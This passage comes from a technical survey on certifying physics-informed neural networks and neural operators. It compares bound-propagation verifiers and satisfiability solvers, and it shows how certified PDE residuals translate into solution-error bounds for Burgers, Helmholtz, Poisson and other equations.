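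| Diffusion-sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days | 4.592 and 4.620 |

For Burgers' equation, any residual tolerance between 0.134 and 0.321 remains undecided. The certificate allows a violation of up to a fifth of the size of the term $u\,u_x$ in the true solution, which reaches 1.57 at the start.

The initial and boundary conditions were much easier to bound. The verifier needed 5,000 splits for each and never took longer than 40 minutes. For the Burgers network, the error at $t = 0$ was 0.0013 in the sample, and the certified upper bound was 0.0016.

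The bounds for Allen–Cahn and diffusion-sorption are the closest in relative terms, within about 1% of the sampled values, but these two networks have the large residuals. The bound on the squared residual exceeds the sampled value by almost the same amount for Allen–Cahn (0.08) as for Burgers (0.085), and the Allen–Cahn excess is negligible only relative to a value of 10.76. For networks accurate enough to be useful, the certified residual is more than twice the sampled one.

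The networks with large residuals were also inaccurate. Compared with a numerical solver, the Allen–Cahn network was wrong by up to 0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1, although its mean error was only 0.0079. The diffusion-sorption network was wrong by up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Burgers network's largest error was 0.0038. The corresponding figure for Schrödinger, 0.00007, seems to be a squared error, because that network is already wrong by 0.008 at $t = 0$. The residual can therefore flag a bad network, but proving a limit on the solution error requires a theorem about the equation, which the next section covers.

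Training the Burgers, Schrödinger and Allen–Cahn networks took between 13 and 24 minutes each, and computing their residual certificates took roughly 350 to 850 times as long.

### Where the time goes

The team also gave ∂-CROWN, IBP and LiRPA 10,000 seconds each, a little under three hours, to bound the Burgers residual. LiRPA is a general version of CROWN that traces every quantity all the way back to the input.

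| Method | Splits made | Certified squared residual | Certified residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 5,000,000 | 2,780 | 53 |
| LiRPA | 19,000 | 178 | 13 |
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13.0 | 3.6 |

IBP made by far the most splits but performed worst because each of its bounds was so loose. LiRPA's bounds can be tighter on a single piece, but it was too slow to bound enough pieces. ∂-CROWN and LiRPA did about equally well on the initial and boundary conditions, where both reduce to ordinary CROWN.

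Even the best of these bounds, 3.6, has little practical use because it is 27 times the largest sampled residual. ∂-CROWN reduced it to 0.321 by making about 15 times as many splits. In two dimensions, 15 times as many equal pieces would each be about a quarter as wide. If the bound's excess over the largest sampled residual shrinks with the square of the width, it should fall by a factor of about 15. It fell by a factor of about 19, so there is no sign that the method had stopped improving, but each further gain requires a proportional increase in computing time.

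Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for equations with higher derivatives, because the network that represents the residual becomes deeper. They also name running time as a main limitation and suggest tighter enclosures and better splitting rules.

Faster hardware could also help. The pieces don't depend on one another, so a program can bound many of them at once, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes for control problems. This batch processing should suit PINNs well, though a graphics processor doesn't guarantee a large gain. On the digit-recognition properties, α-CROWN took 7.67 seconds on a graphics processor and 8.39 seconds on an ordinary processor.

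George and colleagues make the proof more reliable rather than faster. Their system, TorchLean, is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Certifying a trained network usually involves several file formats and programs, and an error in any of them could produce a valid proof about the wrong network. TorchLean defines the network once and uses that definition both to run it and to bound it.

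TorchLean bounds a PINN's output with IBP and CROWN, and its first and second derivatives with separate interval passes. For the Burgers equation, George and colleagues combine these bounds to check the residual against a tolerance at a set of verification points. TorchLean can also represent the rounding in 32-bit arithmetic exactly, but this is slow. In a different experiment, on tuning a neural controller, a step that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with exact rounding. When TorchLean runs a network on a graphics processor, the link between that computation and the proof is tested or assumed rather than proved.

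### Certifying a range of coefficients

A certificate for the Burgers network covers one viscosity. If an engineer knows only that $\nu$ lies between 0.003 and 0.004, certifying separate networks for ten values in that range would leave the values in between uncovered.

Instead, the designer can make $\nu$ a third input and train one network $v(t, x, \nu)$ on the whole range. Its residual is

$$r(t,x,\nu) = v_t + v\,v_x - \nu v_{xx}.$$

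The verifier now bounds this over a three-dimensional box, with the viscosity $\nu$ running from 0.003 to 0.004. The recursions stay the same, since the equation contains no derivative with respect to $\nu$. Only the last term, $\nu v_{xx}$, needs new treatment. It is now a product of two varying quantities instead of a constant times a derivative, so it needs its own McCormick envelope. If $v_{xx}$ varies by 100 within a piece and $\nu$ by 0.001, the envelope adds at most $0.001 \times 100/4 = 0.025$ to the bound. The resulting certificate holds for every viscosity in the range.

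This follows directly from how ∂-CROWN works, but it would take much longer. With viscosity as a third dimension, halving a piece in every direction produces eight parts instead of four. Even if the verifier needed to cut the viscosity range into only ten slices, and each took as long as the original problem, the Burgers certificate would take about a month.

*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also widens the input box, but it bounds the network's output rather than its residual. It does this by applying CROWN to a DeepONet whose inputs are uncertain.

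A wider box also works only when a few numbers describe what varies. If a material's conductivity can vary from place to place, the input is a whole function. Hsiang and colleagues handle such inputs with a version of CROWN described in a later section.

### Satisfiability solvers

Another way to certify a residual is to search for a violation and prove that none exists. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values of a formula's variables make it true. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how researchers have used such solvers, including dReal, to check inequalities that involve neural networks. An early application was to Lyapunov functions, which must satisfy an inequality throughout a region to prove that a controlled system settles down.

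For a PINN, the formula encodes the condition that $|r(t,x)| > \varepsilon$ at some point in the domain. If the solver proves that no such point exists, $\varepsilon$ is a certified bound on $|r|$ over the domain. Repeating the query with smaller values of $\varepsilon$ can tighten the bound.

dReal can handle functions such as tanh, for which exact answers are generally out of reach, because it accepts a small numerical tolerance $\delta$. It either proves that the formula has no solution or reports that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has one. Take the two-neuron network, whose maximum is about 0.3003, and a tolerance of 0.001. If we ask whether the output ever exceeds 0.31, dReal can prove that it doesn't. If we ask about 0.3005, it may report a possible violation, even though there isn't one. The "no" is a proof, but the "yes" needs checking. That is easy here, since evaluating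 the network at the reported point shows whether the violation is real.

dReal also works by splitting the domain and discarding boxes that cannot contain a solution. Its basic test for discarding a box uses intervals, so it can lose the same cancellations as IBP and need a very large number of boxes. An advantage is that it takes the formula as written. The user doesn't have to work out enclosures for $\sigma''$ or a recursion for the second derivative, which makes an SMT solver convenient for small networks and unusual equations.

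### Replacing derivatives by differences

A verifier can also avoid derivative recursions by using finite differences, as many numerical solvers do. For a small step $h$,

$$v''(x) = \frac{v(x+h) - 2v(x) + v(x-h)}{h^2} + \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \le \frac{h^2}{12}\max|v''''|.$$

The fraction contains only outputs of the network, so an ordinary verifier can bound it by treating three copies of the network as one large network.

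Dividing by $h^2$ magnifies uncertainty in the network's outputs. With $h = 0.01$, an uncertainty of 0.0001 in each of the three outputs becomes $4 \times 0.0001/0.0001 = 4$ in the second derivative, unless the verifier can show that the uncertainties cancel. A larger step reduces this problem but increases the remainder. A rigorous bound on the remainder requires a bound on the fourth derivative, which is harder to get than one on the second. If the user leaves the remainder out, the certificate covers the difference equation, not the PDE.

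### Bounding an average instead of a maximum

All these methods bound the largest residual anywhere. Haugen and colleagues instead compute guaranteed limits on $L^p$ norms,

$$\|f\|_{L^p} = \Big(\int |f|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $f$ can be the network, one of its derivatives or a residual that combines them linearly, as in the heat equation. For $p = 2$, this is the averaged norm that appears in many theorems about solution error.

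They divide the domain into cubes of side $h$, evaluate $f$ at the centre of each one and multiply $|f|^p$ by the volume. The sum over all cubes approximates the integral. The approximation would be exact if $f$ were constant within each cube, so its error depends on how fast $f$ can change there. In $d$ dimensions and for $p = 2$, the error from one cube is at most

$$h^{d+1}\sqrt{d} \times \max|f| \times \max\|\nabla f\|,$$

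where $\nabla f$ is the vector of first derivatives and both maxima are over the cube. The technical work lies in computing upper limits for these maxima from the network's weights.

They tried this on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to solve the heat equation in one space dimension. With $h = 0.01$, the results were:

| $p$ | Estimate of $\int \lvert f\rvert^p$ | Guaranteed limit on the error |
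|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.446 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 1.354 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 1.446 | 0.047 |

The $L^2$ norm of this network therefore lies between 1.149 and 1.178, whereas the true solution, $e^{-t}\sin(\pi x)$, has a norm of only 0.66. The difference probably arises because the bounds are for the raw network, before its output is multiplied by a boundary factor such as $1 - x^2$. Dividing the true solution by this factor gives an integral of 1.350 for $p = 2$, and so a norm of 1.162, well within the guaranteed limits.

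The certificate gives both a lower and an upper limit, so applied to the residual, it could prove either that the norm meets a tolerance or that it doesn't. But its accuracy improves slowly as squares are added. The total error limit is roughly proportional to $h$, so making it a hundred times smaller in this example would take 10,000 times as many squares, or about 200 million.

Derivatives add to the computation. To integrate a residual that contains second derivatives, the method needs bounds on third derivatives, and the number of terms in the chain rule grows quickly with the order, from 5 for a third derivative to 203 for a sixth. Haugen and colleagues bound first derivatives for networks of any depth, but second and third derivatives only for networks with two hidden layers, while the Burgers network that ∂-CROWN certified has eight hidden layers.

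## When does nearly satisfying the equation guarantee a nearly correct solution?

How tightly a certified residual bounds the solution error depends on the equation's stability constant. This constant is modest for some equations, but so large for others that even a very small residual bound barely constrains the error.

### Comparing the error with a known sag

The bound for the loaded string, one eighth of the largest residual plus the error at the pegs, comes from comparing the error with a shape we already know. Let $e = v - u$ be the error. Suppose that the residual $r$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size and that the error at the pegs never exceeds $\delta$. Take the sag under a uniform load of 1, $\varphi(x) = x(1-x)/2$, and define

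$$w(x) = \delta + \varepsilon\varphi(x) - e(x).$$

At the endpoints, $\varphi$ is zero and $e$ is at most $\delta$, so $w$ is at least zero. Between them, $-w'' = \varepsilon - r \ge 0$, so $w$ is concave. A concave function that is at least zero at both endpoints is also at least zero between them, so $e \le \delta + \varepsilon\varphi$ everywhere. The same argument with $-e$ gives $-e \le \delta + \varepsilon\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ never exceeds 1/8, $|e| \le \delta + \varepsilon/8$.

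For a membrane stretched over the unit square, the equation is $-u_{xx} - u_{yy} = a$. A theorem called the *maximum principle* replaces the arch argument: if $-w_{xx} - w_{yy} \ge 0$ inside the square and $w \ge 0$ on its edges, then $w \ge 0$ everywhere. The function $x(1-x)/2$ still serves as the comparison function because its second derivative in $y$ is zero. The constant is therefore again 1/8, but the boundary error needs a bound along all four edges.

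Mukherjee and colleagues tested this conversion on a square with the load $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$, apart from a sign. Their network was an extreme learning machine, which has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights and fits only its output weights, by least squares. They cut the square into 10,000 cells and bounded each one with a CROWN-based verifier. The residual was at most 0.0321 and the boundary error at most 0.0000174, which gives

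$$\frac{0.0321}{8} + 0.0000174 = 0.00403.$$

The exact solution is known here, so the verifier could also bound the network's error directly, at 0.0018. The residual certificate guarantees an error below 8% of the true solution's peak, which is about 0.051.

Some of the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from the constant 1/8, because the comparison function describes a membrane held along only two opposite edges. A membrane held along all four edges sags by at most 0.0737 under a uniform load of 1, so 0.0737 can replace 1/8, which would lower the bound to 0.0024.

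### When errors accumulate over time

In a time-dependent problem, the residual keeps adding error as the solution evolves. For the heat equation $u_t = \alpha u_{xx}$, a residual of size $\varepsilon$ can add at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of time. Comparing the error with $B + \varepsilon t$, where $B$ is the larger of the initial and boundary errors, gives

$$\text{largest error up to time } T \;\le\; B + T\varepsilon.$$

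This constant grows with $T$, but the error need not, because heat also leaks out through the ends of the rod. Using the string's comparison function instead bounds the error by $B + \varepsilon/(8\alpha)$ at all times. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ never has to exceed 1.25.

Other equations amplify errors that are already there. Take a system of ordinary differential equations $x' = F(x)$, where $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that two states a distance $d$ apart can separate at a rate of at most $Ld$. The error then grows like a debt with compound interest: the residual adds new debt, and the old debt grows at rate $L$. *Grönwall's inequality* turns this into a bound,

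$$\text{error at time } T \;\le\; e^{LT} \times \text{initial error} \;+\; \frac{e^{LT}-1}{L} \times \text{largest residual}.$$

Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this error bound quickly becomes useless as $LT$ grows. With $L = 5$ and $T = 2$, the factor $e^{LT}$ is about 22,000, and a residual of only 0.001 gives a bound of 4.4.

They reduced the problem for the Van der Pol oscillator,

$$x_1' = x_2, \qquad x_2' = -x_1 + \mu(1 - x_1^2)x_2, \qquad x_1(0) = 1, \quad x_2(0) = 0,$$

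where a larger $\mu$ makes the system stiffer. They split the time interval into short pieces and, on each one, computed a small region guaranteed to contain the solution. They then used the growth rates in that region, with a separate rate for each pair of variables in place of one constant $L$. The satisfiability solver dReal certified the residuals. These are the results for times from 0 to 1:

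| Stiffness $\mu$ | Reference error | Certified bound, $x_1$ | Certified bound, $x_2$ | $x_2$ bound ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0166 | 0.0169 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.00021 | 0.0162 | 0.0296 | 144 |
| 3 | 0.00019 | 0.0236 | 0.0694 | 363 |
| 4 | 0.00070 | 0.0306 | 0.128 | 183 |
| 5 | 0.00122 | 0.0413 | 0.232 | 190 |

From $\mu = 1$ to $\mu = 5$, the bound on $x_2$ rises about fourteenfold and the reference error about fourfold. The paper describes the bounds as more conservative at higher stiffness, which is true of the absolute gap between bound and error, but the ratio of bound to error peaks at $\mu = 3$. Even the lowest ratio is above 50, and the time interval covers only a small part of one oscillation.

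Grönwall's inequality is pessimistic because the Lipschitz constant limits how fast two states can move relative to each other, but doesn't show whether they move apart or together. The equation $x' = -5x$ also has $L = 5$, but every error decays. With no initial error, a residual of 0.001 can never cause an error above 0.0002, which is over twenty thousand times smaller than the bound of 4.4 from Grönwall's inequality.

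Semigroup estimates keep this information. For a linear equation, let $S(t)$ be the operator that carries an initial state forward by time $t$ when there is no forcing. The error is then the initial error carried forward to time $t$, plus every bit of residual carried forward from the moment it entered:

$$e(t) = S(t)\,e(0) + \int_0^t S(t-s)\,r(s)\,ds.$$

If $S(t)$ multiplies the size of a state by at most $Me^{\omega t}$, the same factor limits each contribution. The rate $\omega$ can be negative, as in $x' = -5x$, where it is $-5$. In 2022, Hillebrecht and Unger published a posteriori error bounds for PINNs that don't require the true solution, and they later used semigroup theory to extend the bounds to PDEs. Haugen and colleagues remark that bounds of this type make assumptions at the steps that need numerical integration, and suggest that their own guaranteed integrals could remove some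 of those assumptions.

### What the compactness theorem adds

Stability constants apply to one trained network at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues also study continued training, asking whether a sequence of networks must approach the true solution if the loss keeps shrinking as the number of training points grows. They prove that it need not, using a function that is zero at every training point and equals 1 almost everywhere else.

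Their theorem says that the answer is yes if the networks stay inside a *compact* set, meaning a set in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Some subsequence of the networks converges to a limit.
2. The residuals go to zero along the way. If the residual depends continuously on the function, the limit has zero residual.
3. Only the true solution has zero residual, so the limit is the true solution.
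4. The same holds for every convergent subsequence, so the whole sequence converges to it.

Compactness is also necessary, because any convergent sequence together with its limit is a compact set. In the theorem, the penalty on steep networks described earlier and a term that pins the function's value at one point enforce compactness. Functions that share a slope limit and a pinned value can't form ever-steeper spikes between training points. Versions of the theorem cover mean squared losses and randomly chosen training points.

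For differential equations, a cap on the network's slope is not enough for Step 2. On the string under a uniform load of 1, a network whose residual is the spiky function has a slope of at most 1 however many training points there are, so the cap doesn't exclude it. Its error at the middle stays near 1/8. The residual contains $v''$, and two functions that are close in the maximum norm can have very different second derivatives. Using the theorem here requires measuring closeness in a norm that includes $v''$ and capping how steeply $v''$ can vary. The paper gives formulas for capping the slopes of a network and of its first derivatives, for one type of activation function.

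In experiments on a heat equation in three space dimensions, the computed slope limit fell from 5,357 to 204 as the networks grew from 800 to 6,400 neurons. This fits the theorem's assumption, but only for the slope of the output itself.

Even where it applies, the theorem gives no error for a particular network and no number of training points that would be enough. For a number, Mukherjee and colleagues combine a stability constant $C_0$ with a limit on how much the residual can change between test points:

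$$\text{largest error} \;\le\; C_0 \times \big(\text{largest residual at the test points} + \omega(d)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the greatest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest test point, and $\omega(d)$ is the most that the residual can change over that distance. If a verifier has bounded the residual over the whole domain, the term $\omega(d)$ is unnecessary, and the certified error is $C_0$ times the certified residual.

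### Why not prove accuracy before training?

Theoretical error estimates predate these certificates. Mishra and Molinaro used stability to bound a PINN's error in terms of its training error and the number of training points. Mukherjee and colleagues say that their own bounds, unlike those, don't depend on the unknown solution, so a user can compute them.

A further problem with a bound that assumes training has found the best possible network is that algorithms may be unable to find it reliably. This is Haugen and colleagues' central argument for checking after training. The accuracy threshold mentioned earlier, which no algorithm can reliably beat, appears even in standard optimisation problems, such as fitting data with a small number of variables, when the input is available only to finite precision. Even randomised algorithms can't beat it with a probability above one half. The threshold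 can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the class of problems.

These are worst-case results about particular classes, so they don't prove that training a given PINN will fail. But they mean that a theorem about the best network isn't evidence about a network someone has trained.

A check after training also has to accept good networks, or it is no use. Haugen and colleagues therefore look for equations with a two-sided inequality,

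$$\|u - v\|_X \;\le\; C_1\,\|\text{residual of } v\|_Y \;\le\; C_2\,\|u - v\|_Z.$$

The left half ensures that the check is sound. The right half ensures that as training brings $v$ close to $u$ in the norm $Z$, the residual shrinks and the network eventually passes the check. The norm $Z$ usually has to include derivatives. For example, a check based on the largest residual would reject the string network with the 0.001 ripple for any tolerance below about 0.12.

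### Five equations where the conversion works

Mukherjee and colleagues applied the procedure to five PDEs. "Reference error" is the distance from an exact or numerical solution. Where the exact solution is known, the reference error is often the verifier's upper limit on that distance, so the true error may be smaller.

| Equation | Norm of the error | Certified residual | Certified error | Reference error | Ratio |
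|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 2D | maximum | 0.0321 | 0.00403 | 0.0018 | 2.2 |
| Heat, 1D | maximum | 0.00316 | 0.00345 | 0.00266 | 1.3 |
| Wave, 1D | $L^2$ | 0.0000719 | 0.000465 | 0.000251 | 1.9 |
| Allen–Cahn, 1D | $L^2$ | 0.0228 | 0.0409 | 0.0219 | 1.9 |
| Linear elasticity, 2D | $L^2$, including slopes | 0.00508 | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 1.5 |

For Allen–Cahn and elasticity, the paper prints the residual in the column for the boundary or initial error, and vice versa. The values above are in the order that reproduces the certified errors. Most residual bounds took 30 to 90 minutes to compute on one GPU, and the initial and boundary bounds usually took much less time.

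The heat result is the formula from earlier with $T = 1$: the residual of 0.00316 plus an initial error of 0.00029.

Without forcing, a wave's energy stays constant instead of dying away like heat, so errors grow in proportion to time rather than exponentially. The proof has to bound the initial errors in the solution, its slope and its velocity. It also has to bound the boundary error and its first two time derivatives, because a sudden change at the boundary sends a wave into the interior.

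In the Allen–Cahn equation,

$$u_t = \nu u_{xx} + \rho(u - u^3),$$

a small departure from zero grows at rate $\rho$. The cubic term can only slow the growth of an error, so the proof drops it. With $\rho = 1$ and $T = 1$, the initial error is multiplied by 2.72 and the residual by 1.72. With $\rho = 5$, those factors would be 148 and 29. The printed bound of 0.0409 also seems to use the largest residual as if it were an $L^2$ norm. On an interval of length 2, the $L^2$ norm can be $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, which would raise the bound to about 0.058.

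The elasticity equation describes how a solid deforms under a force. The proof multiplies the boundary error, 0.00072, by 18 and the residual by only 0.5, so the boundary error contributes more than four fifths of the total bound of 0.0155. This step has a gap, because the theorem's norm includes how fast the boundary error varies along the edge, but the paper bounds that norm using only the error's largest value. A tiny but rapid ripple in the error along the edge would break that inequality. Bounding the slope of the error along the edge as well should repair the proof, but until someone does so, 0.0155 isn't a certified bound.

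### Tight residual bounds, useless error bounds

Ratios of 1.3 to 2.2 are unusually good. Hsiang and colleagues applied the same kind of conversion to neural operators, with one fixed input per equation. The last column gives the size of the true solution, which follows from the stated inputs, except for Burgers, where it gives an upper limit.

| Equation | Norm | Certified residual | Certified error | Reference error | Size of the true solution |
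|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | maximum | 0.111 | 0.0162 | 0.0031 | 0.032 |
| Poisson, 2D | maximum | 2.94 | 0.372 | 0.0049 | 0.051 |
| Helmholtz | maximum | 0.283 | 18.03 | 0.00070 | 0.0027 |
| Burgers | $L^2$ | 0.270 | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 0.79 |

Only the bound for the one-dimensional string is smaller than the solution. In the other three cases, a network that always returned zero would have an error smaller than the bound.

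Hsiang and colleagues also computed lower limits for the residual norms, and in these four cases they are within 0.004 of the upper limits, so tighter residual bounds wouldn't help. The looseness comes from converting residual bounds into error bounds, for a different reason in each of the three failures.

**Helmholtz.** The wave number is just below a resonance, so solving the equation multiplies the $\cos(8\pi x)$ component of the residual by 50. The error bound must cover the worst residual of size at most $\varepsilon$, which is a square wave that jumps between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ in step with this cosine. A square wave of height 1 contains a cosine of height $4/\pi$, so the stability constant is about $50 \times 4/\pi \approx 64$, and a residual bound of 0.283 gives an error bound of about $64 \times 0.283 \approx 18$.

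Very little of the actual residual is resonant. An $L^2$ error of 0.00028 is possible only if the resonant part of the residual has an $L^2$ norm below 0.000006, which is less than 0.005% of the whole. Most of the residual consists of other waves, which are smaller in the error than in the residual by a factor of 276 or more. The certificate depends only on the residual's size, not its shape, so its error bound here is four orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

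For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, the constant is only 1/8, the same as for the network that Mukherjee and colleagues certified. But this operator's residual reaches 2.94, although the load never exceeds 1.5. If the residual had that size and the same sign over the whole square, the error in the membrane's displacement would be about 0.2. The actual error is 0.005, so positive and negative parts of the residual must largely cancel, which the conversion from residual to error bound doesn't take into account.

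The two networks were also trained differently. The extreme learning machine minimised the residual directly for a single load, while the operator learned mainly from solved examples of many loads, with a brief final stage that also penalised the residual. The operator's training favours a small error in the solution but does much less to suppress the fine ripples that second derivatives magnify.

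**Burgers.** The proof tracks the squared $L^2$ norm of the error over time:

$$\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2 = -\nu\|e_x\|^2 - \frac12\int v_x e^2\,dx + \int r e\,dx.$$

The first term on the right is viscosity, which damps the error. The second makes the error grow wherever the predicted velocity $v$ falls with $x$, since faster fluid there catches up with slower fluid ahead. The third is the residual's contribution. Hsiang and colleagues split the time from 0 to 1 into 1,024 steps and certified the fastest possible growth rate in each step, using only the network's prediction. The rates ranged from 1.5 to 9.6, and together they allow an initial error to grow by a factor of up to $e^{4.65} \approx 105$.

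The initial error was at most 0.0023, but it alone contributes 0.24 to the final bound, a hundred times the reference error. The certificate would therefore not have been useful even if the residual had been exactly zero. The error would grow that much only if it had the worst possible shape at every moment, concentrated where $v$ falls most steeply. The growth factors are much larger for chaotic equations.

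### Do other norms or estimates give better constants?

Measuring the error in an averaged norm often lowers the constant. For the string, multiply $-e'' = r$ by $e$ and integrate, assuming no error at the pegs. This gives $\|e'\|^2 = \int re \le \|r\|\,\|e\|$, where all norms are $L^2$. A function that vanishes at both pegs also satisfies $\pi\|e\| \le \|e'\|$. Together these give

$$\|e\| \le \frac{1}{\pi^2}\|r\| \approx 0.101\,\|r\|.$$

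On the unit square, the constant falls to $1/(2\pi^2) \approx 0.051$. For the two-dimensional Poisson operator, the $L^2$ bound is 0.048, which is 23 times the reference error, compared with 76 times for the maximum-norm bound. This $L^2$ bound is still larger than the $L^2$ norm of the solution, 0.026.

The method of proof can affect the bound more than the choice of norm. For the heat equation, Mukherjee and colleagues also derived an $L^2$ bound of 0.00745, more than twice their maximum-norm bound. Their proof drops the diffusion term and uses an inequality that makes the error appear to grow with time. Integrating the squared residual over the domain, instead of using its largest value, lowered the bound to 0.00363. Keeping the diffusion term makes errors decay at a rate of $\alpha\pi^2 \approx 0.99$ and gives an $L^2$ bound of about 0.0025 from the original certified values, without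 rerunning the verifier.

For waves, the choice of norm can also change what the verifier must bound, because a wave that is small everywhere can focus and become large at one point. Haugen and colleagues quote a sharp estimate for the wave equation in $d$ space dimensions, which says that bounding the $L^p$ norm of the error requires controlling at least $(d-1)\,|1/2 - 1/p|$ derivatives of the initial error. For $p = 2$, no derivatives are required. For $p = 4$ in three dimensions, the formula gives half a derivative, which in practice means controlling one whole derivative.

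#### Functional error estimates

A residual with fine ripples calls for a different kind of estimate. Functional error estimates, which come from the analysis of finite element methods, use a second function $y$ that approximates the slope of the true solution. For the string, with no error at the pegs,

$$\|e'\| \;\le\; \|v' - y\| + \frac1\pi\|y' + a\|.$$

This holds for every smooth function $y$. Choosing $y = v'$ gives the ordinary residual bound. Choosing $y = u'$, the true slope, makes the last term zero and the bound exact.

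For the network with a ripple of 0.001, the residual of 0.987 gives a maximum-error bound of 0.123. With $y = u'$, the functional estimate gives $\|e'\| \le 0.022$. Because the error is zero at both pegs, its maximum is at most half of $\|e'\|$, or 0.011. This bound is eleven times tighter than the residual bound, though still eleven times the true maximum error.

In practice $u'$ is unknown, but a second network could approximate it. A poor approximation would loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The verifier would also need only first derivatives of the two networks, which are much easier to bound than second derivatives. This looks promising for the two-dimensional Poisson operator, whose constant is acceptable and whose residual mostly cancels. However, it requires training and verifying a second network for every input.

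The same energy argument does not control the error for the Helmholtz equation near a resonance. It produces $\|e'\|^2 - k^2\|e\|^2$ on the left, and that difference can be close to zero even when the error $e$ is large.

#### Treating the dangerous part separately

For Helmholtz, bounding the resonant part of the residual separately would be better, because only that part needs the factor of 50. All the other waves together would contribute at most $0.118/276 \approx 0.0004$ to the $L^2$ error. For the total to be informative, the verifier would have to determine the resonant part to within about 0.00001, roughly 70 times finer than the interval that Hsiang and colleagues obtained for the residual's $L^2$ norm. This may be achievable because the resonant part is an integral of the residual against a cosine, and verifiers can enclose integrals of smooth functions very accurately.

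Another option is to approximate the error itself. The error satisfies a known equation, so a second network $w$ can learn to solve it. If $w$ leaves a smaller residual $r_2$ in that equation, then for a linear problem

$$\text{largest error of } v \;\le\; \text{largest value of } |w| \;+\; C_0 \times \text{largest value of } |r_2|.$$

The large constant now multiplies only the second residual, $r_2$. With the Helmholtz constant of 64, an $r_2$ of 0.0001 would add 0.0064 to the bound, which is still more than twice the largest value of the solution, and an $r_2$ of 0.000001 would add about 0.00006. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Kong and co-workers (2025) constructed error networks recursively to bound the worst-case error for Fokker–Planck equations, which describe how a probability distribution spreads.

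### Bounding the error from below

A user who has no reference solution can't tell whether a large certified error means that the network is bad or that the bound is loose. A lower bound on the error would help distinguish the two cases. *Certifying physics-informed neural networks through lower error bounds* (Ahmadova, 2026) announces such bounds for ordinary differential equations, to complement Hillebrecht and Unger's upper bounds. The lower bounds can be computed from the network and its residual, without the true solution, but the equation must satisfy a strong monotonicity condition or, if it is linear, certain structural assumptions.

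A simple argument shows how a residual can force an error to exist. For $x' = F(x)$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and no initial error, the accumulated residual has to show up either in the error at time $T$ or in the difference between the two values of $F$ along the way. The difference between those values is at most $L$ times the error, so

$$\text{largest error up to time } T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + LT}\left|\int_0^T r(t)\,dt\right|.$$

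With $L = 5$, $T = 2$ and a constant residual of 0.001, the error must reach at least 0.00018 at some time, so it violates a tolerance of 0.0001, which no upper bound could establish. For comparison, Grönwall's upper bound was 4.4, and the true error for $x' = -5x$ is 0.0002. If the residual alternates in sign, its integral is small and the lower bound is much less useful.

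## How can one certificate cover a whole set of inputs?

Each solution-error bound in the previous section holds for only one input. If an engineer changes the load on the string by a thousandth, the certificate no longer applies. Hsiang and colleagues solve part of this problem. Their verifier takes a set of input functions and computes two curves that enclose the neural operator's output for every function in the set, at every position. To do this, they rebuild IBP and CROWN to pass functions, instead of lists of numbers, from layer to layer.

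### The set of allowed loads

The set contains every load $a$ that satisfies

$$\underline{a}(x) \le a(x) \le \overline{a}(x), \qquad |a'(x)| \le M_a \qquad \text{for all } x.$$

For the string, this is the perturbation set described earlier, which contains the loads within 0.001 of the original load, $a_0(x) = \sin(2\pi x) + \tfrac12\cos(4\pi x)$, that also satisfy a slope limit $M_a$ of about 12.6 and a limit on the second derivative. Nearly all of the slope limit allows for the slope of $a_0$ itself, which can't exceed $4\pi$.

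The verifier divides the string into $Q = 1{,}048{,}576$ cells and tracks values at one node per cell. Within a cell, an allowed load can change by at most $12.6/Q \approx 0.000012$, which is small compared with 0.001. With only 64 cells, it could change by 0.2, and the uncertainty between nodes would be much larger than the perturbation.

$Q$ is separate from the network's resolution, which is 64 grid points here. Increasing $Q$ tightens the bound without changing the operator, while changing the resolution changes the operator that runs.

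### Integrals with a proved error bound

Each layer of a Fourier neural operator computes an integral, $\int \kappa(x-s)\,z(s)\,ds$, where $z$ is the previous layer's output. The kernel $\kappa$ is a finite sum of waves, so the verifier can evaluate it and its derivatives anywhere, but it has only bounds on the values and slopes of $z$. Ordinary numerical integration approximates an integral with a weighted sum without accounting for the error, which a certificate has to bound.

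For perturbed inputs, Hsiang and colleagues evaluate the integrand $f$ at two points in each cell, 21% and 79% of the way across, and give each the weight $h/2$, where $h$ is the cell's width. This amounts to replacing $f$ at every position by its value at the nearer point. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $M$ in the cell, the replacement is wrong by at most $M$ times the distance to that point, and this distance averages $0.128h$. The error for the cell is therefore at most

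$$0.128\,h^2 M.$$

Summing over the cells gives $0.128\,hM$ for the unit interval. With $M = 12.6$, that is 0.025 for 64 cells and 0.0000015 for a million.

A much better integration rule is available when the input is fixed and the activation is smooth, as tanh is. Gauss–Legendre integration with $n$ points is exact for polynomials up to degree $2n-1$, and a smooth function is very nearly a polynomial on a short interval. On an interval of half-width $h$, the error is at most $\tfrac{16}{3}hM\,4^{-2n}$, where $M$ is now a bound on $|f|$ over a disc of radius $4h$ in the complex plane. Each extra point makes this error bound 16 times smaller.

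In a test on a small tanh network with no perturbation, this rule confined the output to an interval less than $10^{-75}$ wide in about ten seconds. That precision isn't guaranteed, because the calculation doesn't account for rounding. The Arb library does account for it, but would have needed an estimated five to six days for a two-dimensional network that took the Gauss–Legendre rule 25 seconds. For perturbed inputs, the choice of rule hardly matters because the integration error is a small part of the bound.

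### IBP with curves instead of numbers

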